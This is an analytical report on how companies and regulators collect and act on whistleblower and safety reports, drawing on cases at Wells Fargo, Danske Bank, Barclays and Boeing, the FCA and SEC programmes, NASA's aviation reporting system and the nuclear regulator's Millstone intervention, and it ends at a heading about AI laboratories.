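Fewer than one report in 100 concerned accounting, the original reason for the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement. That is roughly 14,000 reports, or about 14 per company over the whole period. The accounting share fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act began to offer rewards for taking such information to the regulator. Some accountants may have gone to the regulator instead, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of report increased.

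The researchers then tested whether companies with more reports later faced more fines and lawsuits, as expected if they simply had more problems, or fewer, as expected if reports helped managers to fix problems early. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid less for both.

*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses it more than five-sixths of the others do. The company that used it more had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The draft found no sign that companies with greater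 use had more external reports to regulators.

This is good evidence against treating a high count as a bad sign in itself, but weaker evidence that the reports prevented the lawsuits. According to the same summary, companies that used their systems more were also more profitable, while companies with weak corporate governance or more signs of managers adjusting the accounts to flatter their profits used them less. A well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as better products or more careful lawyers. The researchers controlled for related differences they could measure, but how seriously a manager takes a complaint is hard to measure.

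Directors also can't use the study to interpret a change at their own company. A company whose staff have just discovered a serious fraud may receive more reports this year and more lawsuits next year. A board that orders managers to log every conversation will raise the number of reports without fixing any problems, so it shouldn't expect fewer lawsuits.

### One safety warning among 200 reports

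A company with about 12,000 staff and NAVEX's median reporting rate receives about 200 reports a year. With the mix that Stubben and Welch found, about 110 would concern personnel matters, 31 business integrity, 16 workplace safety and one or two accounting. Because falsified records count as business integrity, the engineer's report about the brakes could be in the same category as an undeclared conflict of interest. A director who saw only the total would not know that one of the 31 was about lifts.

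The trend would not help either. If reports of a danger to the public doubled from one to two, their share would rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Personnel complaints could easily vary by ten a year by chance, which would stand out much more on a chart. Wrongly rejecting the brake report would also lower the substantiation rate by only half a percentage point.

Directors need a rule that sends certain reports to the board based on what they allege. It could cover any report alleging that someone might die or be seriously injured, that the accounts may be false, that an executive is involved, or that the company has ignored an earlier warning. The rule should apply before anyone decides whether the allegation is true. Otherwise, a manager implicated in a report could keep it from the board by offering a plausible excuse.

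A misfiled report will slip past the rule. A director who reads a random 20 of the 200 reports has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it. It would be better for internal audit to read all 200, which might take a couple of days a year, and give the audit committee a one-line description of each. The PRA sensibly expects firms to separate genuine whistleblowing from personnel grievances that another department could handle better, but someone should check the reports they screen out.

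### How targets spoil the figures

A figure becomes less useful to directors once a manager's bonus depends on it. If the target is fewer reports, the easiest way to meet it is to discourage people from reporting. Even when no bonus is involved, companies may want low numbers because a court can order them to hand over their records in a lawsuit, as Stubben and Welch point out.

A target for more reports is no better, because managers can meet it by logging trivial questions, asking staff to submit the same concern twice, or counting conversations they used to leave out.

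The seven firms in ASIC's closer study used several other measures, and each has a similar weakness. They took short investigations as a good sign, but an investigator can shorten a case by skipping the repair log. They also took few retaliation complaints as a good sign, but people who fear more retaliation don't complain about what has already happened. Some treated a low share of anonymous reports as a sign of trust, but a company could lower that share by making its anonymous web form hard to find.

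They also took a high or rising substantiation rate as a sign of good-quality reports. Suppose a company investigates 100 reports and finds 30 of them true. The next year it receives 100 similar reports but declines to investigate the 40 that look hardest to prove, six of which are true. It confirms 24 of the remaining 60, so its substantiation rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent while six real problems continue.

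Directors can still use all these figures to decide what to ask about, as long as nobody's pay depends on them. If the board wants to reward good work, it could base part of managers' bonuses on whether they completed the retaliation checks on time and corrected the problems that investigators confirmed. Internal audit would have to verify both, because managers can sign off retaliation checks that never happened, just as they can with brake tests.

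## What happened to internal warnings at banks

Bonuses tied to numerical targets can also cause the wrongdoing that employees report. At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, branch staff had to meet demanding sales goals, and some met them by opening accounts that customers had not authorised. Other employees reported this and investigators confirmed many of the cases, but the practice continued for years.

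### Wells Fargo dismissed staff and kept the sales goals

The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors published after their lawyers conducted 100 interviews. The bank's internal investigators first noticed a rise in cases in 2002. In August 2004 one of their managers wrote that staff felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them, and suggested reducing or abolishing the goals. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer received the manager's report, but the directors found no evidence that anyone took it further.

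In July 2012 the head of corporate security warned senior auditors of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters" and of rising reports to the EthicsLine, the bank's hotline. The auditors did not follow up, and one said he had assumed the head of security was doing so. In December 2013 they rated the bank's detection of sales violations "Effective", partly because the bank was finding and dismissing the culprits.

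Employees reported sales violations, investigators confirmed them, and 935 people left over them in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012, so the channel was working by the usual measures. But the bank treated each case as the fault of one dishonest employee, and so gave each replacement the same sales goals. Nobody with the power to change those goals was asking why so many people were breaking the same rule.

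Wells Fargo's board knew little of this. Before 2014, the audit committee's papers grouped sales violations with embezzlement, expense fraud and tellers who forced their cash drawers to balance. The risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the retail division, but in May 2015 executives told it about only 230. The division had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone. Directors learned the full figure, about 5,300 in just over five years, from the bank's settlements with the authorities in September 2016. They concluded that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her risk officer had kept the number from them. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed.

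The share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, a warning sign that did not depend on anyone speaking up. Customers leave accounts empty for many reasons, but a director who saw this fall alongside the rising number of dismissals would have had good reason to ask about the goals.

The directors were partly judging themselves, since the four who led the inquiry included the chair of the risk committee, as a California State Assembly paper notes. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they largely ignored the board's central role in their report. The directors did, however, admit that the board should have demanded more detailed plans and pressed harder to replace Tolstedt. Their account of what the committee papers contained is easier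 to trust than how they divided the blame.

The report is weakest on retaliation. The directors' lawyers had found no pattern of it, but their review was unfinished. The bank's outside employment lawyers had examined files on 885 employees, including people who had called the EthicsLine, given their names and faced disciplinary action within a year. Eight files raised concerns. Some callers would have faced discipline anyway, and a manager who wants to punish a caller can usually find another reason. A better test would compare how often the bank disciplined callers with how often it disciplined similar employees who had not called.

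In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered Wells Fargo, in two separate cases, to reinstate former managers in the Los Angeles area. One had lost their job in 2010 and the other in 2011, both after reporting suspected wrongdoing. One was awarded about $5.4 million. The bank could still contest the orders before a judge. An employee who wins such a case may still have spent six years or more out of the job.

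### Danske Bank investigated, then stopped

At Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, a single detailed warning went straight to senior people. Howard Wilkinson, who worked at the bank's Estonian branch, wrote it, according to a document from the Danish courts (Danmarks Domstole). The branch had several thousand customers from outside Estonia, many of them connected with Russia. About €200 billion passed through these customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015. Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that the bank commissioned to investigate, expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious (*Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch*, 2018).

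On 27 December 2013 Wilkinson emailed a member of the executive board and staff in compliance, internal audit and the Baltic business. He wrote that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals and described a customer that had filed false accounts in Britain. The recipients responded well at first, sending in auditors from outside the branch, who confirmed some of the allegations within six weeks. A branch employee told the auditors that the branch did not identify some clients' real owners because doing so could cause the clients problems if the Russian authorities asked. Executives then restricted new offshore accounts and stopped a risky bond-trading business.

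The investigation lost its way over the following months.

| 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | A working group discusses disciplining staff and informing regulators, but completes neither |
| March and April | Internal audit gives the branch its worst rating, and consultants find 17 serious weaknesses in its controls |
| Spring | The legal department hires outside investigators to look into misconduct by senior staff, and two executive board members overrule it |
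| 27 May | The legal department asks compliance to bring the matter to an end, using a list of allegations that omits collusion between staff and customers |
| 16 June | Compliance has verified five allegations and is still checking two. It has not verified, or has only partly verified, another seven, and plans very little further work on them |
| October | Internal audit's quarterly report repeats the business side's statement that the bank has investigated all the allegations |

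The bank had confirmed enough of Wilkinson's 14 allegations to know that he was a serious witness, yet it closed the case with half of them unresolved. A director could have exposed this by asking how many the bank had disproved. Instead, executives and directors received assurances, which Bruun & Hjejle found had no basis.

The bank also focused on improving its procedures while risky customers kept their accounts. According to a presentation in May 2014, these customers brought in 90 per cent of the bank's pre-tax profit in Estonia, which gave executives a financial reason not to close the accounts quickly. The last accounts closed only in early 2016, after the Estonian regulator had issued a highly critical report and the last outside bank processing the branch's dollar payments had withdrawn.

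The inquiry found no formal exchange between the head office and a regulator about the warning, though one email mentions an informal call to the Estonian authority. Compliance staff had argued in February that there was nothing to report because they did not yet suspect money laundering. They wanted something close to proof before making a report, but the purpose of such a report is to let the authorities look for proof. The public learned of Wilkinson's warning through a leak, which OCCRP's *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia* (2018) described more than four years after he sent the warning.

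Bruun & Hjejle did not call its inquiry impartial because the firm also advised Danske Bank on other matters. It concluded that the board, its chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties to the bank. That conclusion warrants more caution than the inquiry's chronology, which quotes dated emails and minutes throughout.

### Barclays' chief executive searched for the author

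At Barclays, the warning reached the board and the compliance department began to investigate. But the complaint was partly about the chief executive, Jes Staley, who could give orders to the bank's security staff.

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018), a director received an anonymous letter on 21 June 2016 from someone claiming to be a shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a particular employee and how Staley had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer. A second letter with similar concerns, apparently from an employee, arrived three days later.

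Staley did not try to identify the second author, because he recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might apply. But on 28 June he told the security department to find out who had written the first letter. Colleagues advised him against it the next day and the search stopped. On 8 July compliance staff told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and ordered the search to resume without checking. Security staff never identified the author.

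Barclays already had a whistleblowing team, a policy that protected anonymous reporters and, under new British rules, a whistleblowers' champion. But the policy covered only employees, so it couldn't reliably protect an anonymous writer, because nobody could know whether it applied until someone had identified the writer. The whistleblowing team treated letters from employees and outsiders alike, but Staley relied on the distinction between them. Since September 2016 the British rules have covered concerns from anyone, as the FCA noted when it announced his fine.

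The first search lasted a day because colleagues objected, and the second went ahead because Staley did not tell compliance about it. A company can prevent such searches by giving its security and IT departments a standing written instruction to refuse any request to identify a whistleblower unless the head of whistleblowing has approved it. If the request comes from an executive, the departments should also tell the chair of the audit committee.

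The two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430, about a sixth of the £3.88 million he earned in 2017, according to the Law Gazette. They did not find that he had lacked integrity, and he kept his job, which some commentators criticised, according to MinterEllison's *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR*. The regulators did not fine Barclays, but they required it to tell them each year, until the end of 2020, about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, as the Bank of England announced. New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018 for weaknesses in its governance and controls. Fining the bank seems better suited to the problem, because security staff had followed an order that the bank's rules should have required them to refuse.

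### What the British regulator does with a report

A bank employee who doubts that an internal report will work can report externally to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) counts 1,375 reports in the year to March 2026, 22 per cent more than the year before. The FCA closed 1,252 cases in the same period.

| Result | What it includes | Cases closed |
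|---|---|---|
| Significant action to manage harm | Enforcement, an expert review of the firm, or limits on what a firm or person may do | 59 (5%) |
| Action to reduce harm | Visiting a firm, asking it for information, or having it attest that it follows the rules | 464 (37%) |
| Informed the authority's work | No direct action on that report | 662 (53%) |
| Recorded for future reference | No sign of harm | 43 (3%) |
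| Other | Duplicates, very limited detail, or matters outside its remit | 24 (2%) |

The authority says whistleblowers' information led to 523 instances of direct action, the sum of the first two rows. That is 42 per cent of the cases it closed. It is not a share of the 1,375 new reports, because some of the closed cases probably began in earlier years. In this total, a request for information counts the same as an enforcement case.

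The 5 per cent figure is a better guide to how often a report leads to drastic action, but it isn't a success rate, because some reports are mistaken and a firm may correct a problem after one visit. The share also varies during the year. According to the FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1*, 23 of the 265 cases closed between January and March 2026 led to significant action, or 9 per cent, compared with 36 of the year's other 987, or less than 4 per cent. Several reports about the same firm may close together, so a higher share in one quarter is weak evidence that the regulator has become tougher.

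About 68 per cent of people who reported to the authority gave their contact details, while at a typical company with a hotline more than half of reports are anonymous. The authority takes this as a sign of strong trust, which may be true of the people who write to it, but people who distrust it probably don't write.

Whistleblowers get a letter when their case closes, but confidentiality law limits what the authority can tell them. If the authority restricts a firm's activities, the employee may read about it in the news. But if it asks the firm for documents and the firm quietly changes a practice, the employee may never find out that the report mattered.

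### What the American regulator pays

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in penalties. Awards for each action must total between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). When the maximum award would be no more than $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30 per cent, unless the person helped very little, took part in the wrongdoing or waited unreasonably long to report it.

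The award money comes from a fund financed by penalties. A whistleblower can still win an award and receive nothing. This happened in 2025 to a person whose information had saved SEC staff considerable time. The SEC had collected no money in that case when it made its decision.

In the year to September 2026, the latest with figures, the SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a summary from an American law firm that represents whistleblowers. The table compares these figures with those for the two previous years. The figures for fiscal year 2024 come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

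| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The total varies widely from year to year because one very large case can make up most of it. The number of awards is steadier, and it rose by about a third in 2026.

Few people who send the SEC a tip get paid. It received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. Dividing the $60 million it awarded that year among the other 15,000 gives about $4,000 per tip. This is only a rough guide, since awards usually follow tips sent years earlier, and an insider with documents is much more likely to get one than an outsider who only suspects wrongdoing. Most people who apply for an award are also turned down. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, calculates that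 the SEC granted about 16 per cent of the claims it decided in 2025, down from 35 per cent in 2024.

Future whistleblower awards may be smaller. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, both lower than the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC pays awards only after a case succeeds, so the effect on whistleblowers could take several years to appear.

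### Whether rewards draw reports away from companies

Critics object that rewards encourage employees to skip the internal channel. An accountant who tells her audit committee about a small fraud may get it stopped, and then there is no penalty and no award. She might receive a very large award if she waits until the fraud has grown.

The SEC's rules reduce this temptation. The agency can increase an award if the whistleblower used the company's own reporting system, and can reduce it for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. But whistleblowers don't have to report internally. They also have a reason besides the award to contact the SEC, because the Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation to people who have reported to the agency.

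Most insiders who win SEC awards seem to have raised their concerns internally first. In its report for fiscal 2017, the SEC said that about 83 per cent of award recipients who had worked for the company concerned had done so, or had understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. This is evidence against the claim that rewarded whistleblowers routinely bypass their employers, but it covers only successful claimants and doesn't show what they would have done without the prospect of a reward.

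A fall in the share of whistleblowers who report internally first would not prove that companies were receiving fewer reports. Suppose that without rewards, 60 of every 100 witnesses report, all of them internally. Rewards persuade another 20 to report, and 12 of the 80 go straight to the regulator. The share who report internally first falls from 100 to 85 per cent, but the number of internal reports rises from 60 to 68.

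Studies of company records and known frauds give some support to both sides. Stubben and Welch found that accounting's share of internal reports fell after 2010, which fits the critics' objection but does not prove it. Accounting reports are so rare that losing many of them would barely change a company's total, but it could deprive the audit committee of the reports it most needs.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the alleged frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards lead more employees to expose fraud, although health care differs from other industries in many other ways. The researchers did not count internal reports.

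The evidence suggests that rewards encourage some people to speak up who would otherwise stay silent. It is unclear whether companies lose a few accounting reports to the regulator as a result. A company that worries about this can encourage employees to report internally by responding faster than the regulator. An enforcement case takes years, while the company can acknowledge a report within a week and tell the employee what it is doing.

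### Warnings that worked

The cases at Wells Fargo, Danske Bank and Barclays are well known because the failures became public. If a bank closes a suspicious account the week after an employee reports it, there is no scandal, inquiry or official report.

Scandals can't show how often internal channels fail. Suppose that banks receive 1,000 serious warnings and handle 900 of them properly, and that ten of the 100 failures become scandals. Someone who studies those ten will find a mishandled warning every time, even though banks handled 90 per cent of warnings properly. They would find the same thing if banks had mishandled 500 warnings and ten of those had become scandals.

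These cases also can't show which safeguards work. Barclays had a whistleblowers' champion when Staley ordered his search, but so did other large British banks where nothing similar came to light. To find out whether champions help, a researcher would have to compare banks with and without them, including banks that never had a scandal.

Hindsight also makes the right warning look easier to spot than it was. An investigator who reads the 2004 memo at Wells Fargo knows what happened next, but its recipients had many other memos to read. This excuse is weaker at Danske Bank, which counted only four whistleblower cases in 2013, so executives could hardly have missed Wilkinson's email among the others.

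Case studies can show how a failure happens. Danske Bank handled one internal warning well for six weeks and then badly for six months, with largely the same people in charge. The main changes were that outside auditors had finished their work and the remaining questions were about the conduct of the bank's own senior staff. To look for the same pattern, a company's internal auditors could compare 20 reports that led to a correction with 20 that didn't, and check at what point each investigation stopped and who stopped it.

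## How aviation and nuclear power collect safety concerns

American aviation has a system for collecting warnings about near misses, so that someone can correct a hazard before it kills anyone. In banking, the public usually learns how a bank handled a warning only after a scandal.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a warning that reached too few pilots. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation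 Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then agreed to pay the space agency NASA to run the reporting system, which opened in April 1976.

### What NASA does with a report

Suppose a pilot descends too early because two figures on a chart are easy to confuse, and nobody is hurt.

1. She sends NASA a description of what happened, with her name and telephone number on a separate strip.
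2. An analyst who knows her branch of aviation reads it, and may ring her if something is unclear.
3. NASA returns the strip to her with a date stamp and keeps no copy. The analyst also removes anything in the report that could identify her.
4. If the chart needs correcting, NASA alerts whoever can correct it.
5. NASA may add the report to a public database or print part of it in a monthly newsletter, so that other pilots can learn from it.

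Her report is therefore confidential when NASA receives it and becomes anonymous when the strip goes back.

NASA can't punish her, and the FAA's rules forbid it to use her report against her. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days, she has had no violation in the past five years and the event doesn't suggest that she is unfit to fly. The stamped strip proves that she reported in time.

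The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, with the reporter's name attached. A mechanic who reports that a colleague forged an inspection record could therefore lose her confidentiality. The system is much better suited to reports of honest mistakes and badly designed equipment than to cases like the false brake record. The FAA's promise also doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own staff.

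### Ten thousand reports a month

According to NASA, the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It received slightly fewer reports than usual in February 2026.

| Who reported | Reports in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 |
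| Military and others | 672 |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 |
| Mechanics | 260 |
| Dispatchers | 233 |
| Total | 8,846 |

NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airports. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports can still be useful, because many may describe the same hazard and researchers can study them together. NASA says that such reports contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

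These counts can't serve as accident rates because the system excludes accidents and reporting is voluntary. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. Two pilots and a controller may all report the same near miss. Pilots who suspect that the FAA has noticed their mistake also have more to gain from reporting than flight attendants do. The 260 reports from mechanics therefore don't show that mechanics make fewer mistakes than pilots.

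Trends in safety reports are as hard to interpret as trends in company hotline reports. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that monthly reports to a similar programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, while the rule violations among them fell from six to none. The foundation that runs the programme suggested that flying might have become safer, that winter weather had raised the January figure, or that fewer people were taking part. AIN thought the last explanation might be more likely, because reporting through other systems remained high.

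The reports are better evidence that a hazard exists than of how common it is. If 50 pilots independently describe the same chart as confusing, the publisher should review it, regardless of how many other pilots didn't report it.

### What an expert panel found at Boeing

A manufacturer's own channel is at a disadvantage because the company that receives the report also employs the reporter and pays for any correction. In 2019, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for concerns about safety, quality and ethics. A 2020 law required the FAA to convene independent experts to review Boeing's safety culture.

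The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. Its findings appear in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. This may have made some employees more guarded. The panel also did not publish how many interviewees held each view, so the report does not show how widespread the problems were.

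Employees did not understand which of several reporting systems to use, or when. They preferred to tell their manager instead, as most employees elsewhere do. The panel could not confirm that managers recorded or resolved these concerns systematically. Employees who used a formal system were not consistently told the outcome, and interviewees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity.

The panel was also worried that a manager who set employees' pay and decided on promotions could be assigned to investigate safety reports from the same part of the company. Some employees hesitated to report because of this. The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for staff to trust.

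Retaliation was a particular concern for the more than 1,000 people at Boeing who approve designs or inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them into a separate reporting line, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate against them through salary decisions and the ranking that determines who is laid off first. Some of these people reported changes to their assignments that they had not requested.

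### Thirty-five reports about one instruction

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so contractors could repair rivets, and someone had closed it without the four bolts that secure it.

Company rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a finished part. The record would have triggered an inspection, but nobody created one. The instruction explaining when to create one was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than requirements, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

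Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees sent Speak Up 35 reports about this instruction. By the end of that period, Boeing had closed 25 and was still investigating the other ten. Some may have arrived in the three months after the accident. But Boeing also had warnings from its own audits and from the FAA, and in June 2023 it had begun a formal assessment of the risk. It had not finished that assessment when workers opened the plug in September, or when the plug blew off. More reports might have added urgency, but the main failure was that Boeing had not corrected a problem it already knew about.

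The NTSB interviewed 15 production managers, workers and contractors about safety culture. Most knew of the company's reporting systems, but few had used them. Most were comfortable raising concerns with a manager, although a few doubted that a report would achieve anything or feared it would reflect badly on them. One team leader did not trust the systems' anonymity and felt he had suffered reprisals after the accident, as Boeing tried to find out who had opened the plug. Nobody who gave evidence said they knew who had opened it.

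NASA's system would not have protected these workers after the accident. Its protection is more useful earlier, when someone realises she forgot a record and can still say so before the aircraft leaves. The expert panel recommended that every Boeing site have a similar programme, which encourages employees to report safety problems without punishment. The machinists' union in Washington state, where the factory is, already had one, so a written agreement was evidently not enough.

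### Boeing's reply and the figures since

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) states that employees who raise a concern can now follow its status on a private page, and that the company shares figures on reports and outcomes with its staff. Boeing also no longer assigns a report to the employee's direct manager. This only partly answers the panel's objection, which was to investigations anywhere in the employee's chain of command. Excluding every manager above the employee would answer it better.

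Speak Up reports rose by 220 per cent from 2023 to 2024 and nearly quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, which Boeing takes as a sign of growing trust. Most of the increase came in 2024, the year of the accident, when reports more than tripled. They grew by no more than about 25 per cent the year after. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024), reports in January and February 2024 were already up more than 500 per cent on the same months of 2023. The panel's recommendations could not have had much effect by then.

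Staff may have trusted the channel more, but they had also just seen the harm a missing record could cause, and managers were urging them to report. Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* points out that Boeing did not disclose the number of reports behind the 220 per cent figure, so outsiders can't calculate a reporting rate.

A survey of the Boeing staff who act for the FAA is more informative. An outside company asked them whether anyone had interfered with their work in the past year. The share who said yes fell from 13.9 per cent in 2022 to 12.1 per cent in 2023 and 8.9 per cent in 2024. About two thirds of the more than 900 staff surveyed in 2024 replied, so 8.9 per cent is roughly 54 people. Some of those who did not reply may have been afraid to. Boeing reports a statistically significant improvement between 2022 and 2025, when 62 per cent replied.

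Other figures are less informative about Speak Up. Boeing (2026) reports that its separate ethics line received 6,865 contacts in the year to October 2025. Of these, 4,624 were requests for an investigation, and 3,324 of those contained enough information to investigate. The company gives a substantiation rate of 42 per cent. If that is a share of the 3,324, about 30 per cent of all the requests were substantiated. Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) reports that in another company survey, 79 per cent of employees said they were proud to work at Boeing, up 12 percentage points. Pride is a poor measure of willingness to report, since a proud employee may be reluctant to embarrass the company.

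The best sign of progress is that Boeing has changed the rule people complained about. In 2025 it shortened the instruction on removing parts, retrained production staff and began random audits of documented removals. These audits should improve existing records, but they can't find unrecorded removals. To find those, an inspector would have to first check the aircraft for disturbed parts and then ask for the records.

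The FAA has meanwhile fined Boeing and relaxed its controls on the company. In January 2026 Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for a series of violations (Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*). Among other things, the FAA had found that a Boeing employee pressed a co-worker acting for the agency to approve a 737 MAX, although the co-worker had judged that it did not meet the standards. In July the FAA said it would let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, citing months of data on production quality.

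Nobody outside Boeing has published a good measure of whether its factory workers trust Speak Up. The NTSB planned a survey of safety culture, but the aviation site AvGeekery reports that a long work stoppage at the company limited it. The board then recommended that the FAA convene a new independent panel, according to the NTSB report *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

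In November 2026 Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference that executives who rely only on dashboards may lose touch, because difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor. According to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026), he also stressed that people will keep reporting only if they feel protected. The day before, Boeing's commercial division had announced it would cut 5 per cent of its workforce, which makes independent checks for retaliation more urgent.

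### What the nuclear regulator expects

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects every nuclear plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". In such an environment, employees feel free to raise safety concerns, and managers review them promptly, prioritise them by danger and tell the person who raised them what happened. The commission set this out in a 1996 policy statement. The policy is not binding, but a separate regulation forbids retaliation, and the commission can fine a company that breaks it.

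An engineer at a nuclear plant normally starts with her supervisor or the plant's system for logging faults. If she doesn't trust them, she can go to the employee concerns programme, an office outside her chain of command that takes concerns in confidence and either investigates them or has someone else do so. The programme resembles a hospital's speak-up guardian but has more power to investigate. She can also go straight to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has inspectors at every operating plant and calls such reports allegations.

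The NRC's inspectors also examine the channel. They ask employees whether they would raise a concern, whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so, and whether they trust the concerns programme. If the NRC believes that fear is discouraging people from speaking up, it can write to the company and demand an explanation, as it did in 2016 over control-room operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. Regulators rarely interview staff at banks or brake manufacturers about such things.

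The number of allegations made to the NRC is most useful alongside the plant's own count of concerns. If employees at one plant take 200 concerns to the company and five to the NRC in a year, while those at a similar plant take 40 and 20, staff at the first plant probably have more confidence in their managers, even though they raise far more concerns.

### Millstone

Events at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, strongly influenced the NRC's approach. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, discovered that workers were moving all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. The plant's safety analysis had assumed that most of the fuel would normally stay in the reactor, and that workers would let fuel cool for longer before moving it. Galatis pressed managers for many months to correct this before he went to the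 NRC. Some NRC staff had known about the practice for years and had not stopped it.

Galatis's case became national news when *Time* magazine put it on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of service, and the NRC later decided that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. A review group set up by the NRC found that the problems went well beyond Galatis's case. Managers had been reluctant to admit mistakes, had not resolved problems effectively and had given employees who raised concerns poor support. The company's concerns programme had not worked well either. Millstone had also been one of the country's largest sources of allegations to the NRC, a sign that its employees no longer trusted the company to deal with their concerns.

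In October 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The company also had to pay for an NRC-approved independent organisation to check that it carried out the plan. Regulators normally look at whether equipment is safe, but here the NRC made the treatment of employees a condition of restarting a reactor.

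The independent overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed employees repeatedly and presented its results at public meetings. It and the company judged progress on four questions:

- whether employees were willing to raise concerns
- whether their managers resolved those concerns
- whether the concerns programme worked
- whether management could recognise and correct trouble spots, including retaliation

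The fourth question became important in 1997, when managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns. The company reversed its decision and set up a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary action before it took effect. Few companies have such a board, though it would be cheap and would prevent some retaliation.

The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never reopened. Employees had become more willing to raise concerns by then, but so much had changed at once that nobody can say which measure was responsible. Northeast Utilities had brought in new senior managers and spent heavily on repairs, and it was losing a great deal of money every month the reactors stood idle. Any company would probably find a way to listen to its staff if it had to convince an outsider that they were unafraid before it could reopen.

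### Which of these conditions AI laboratories have

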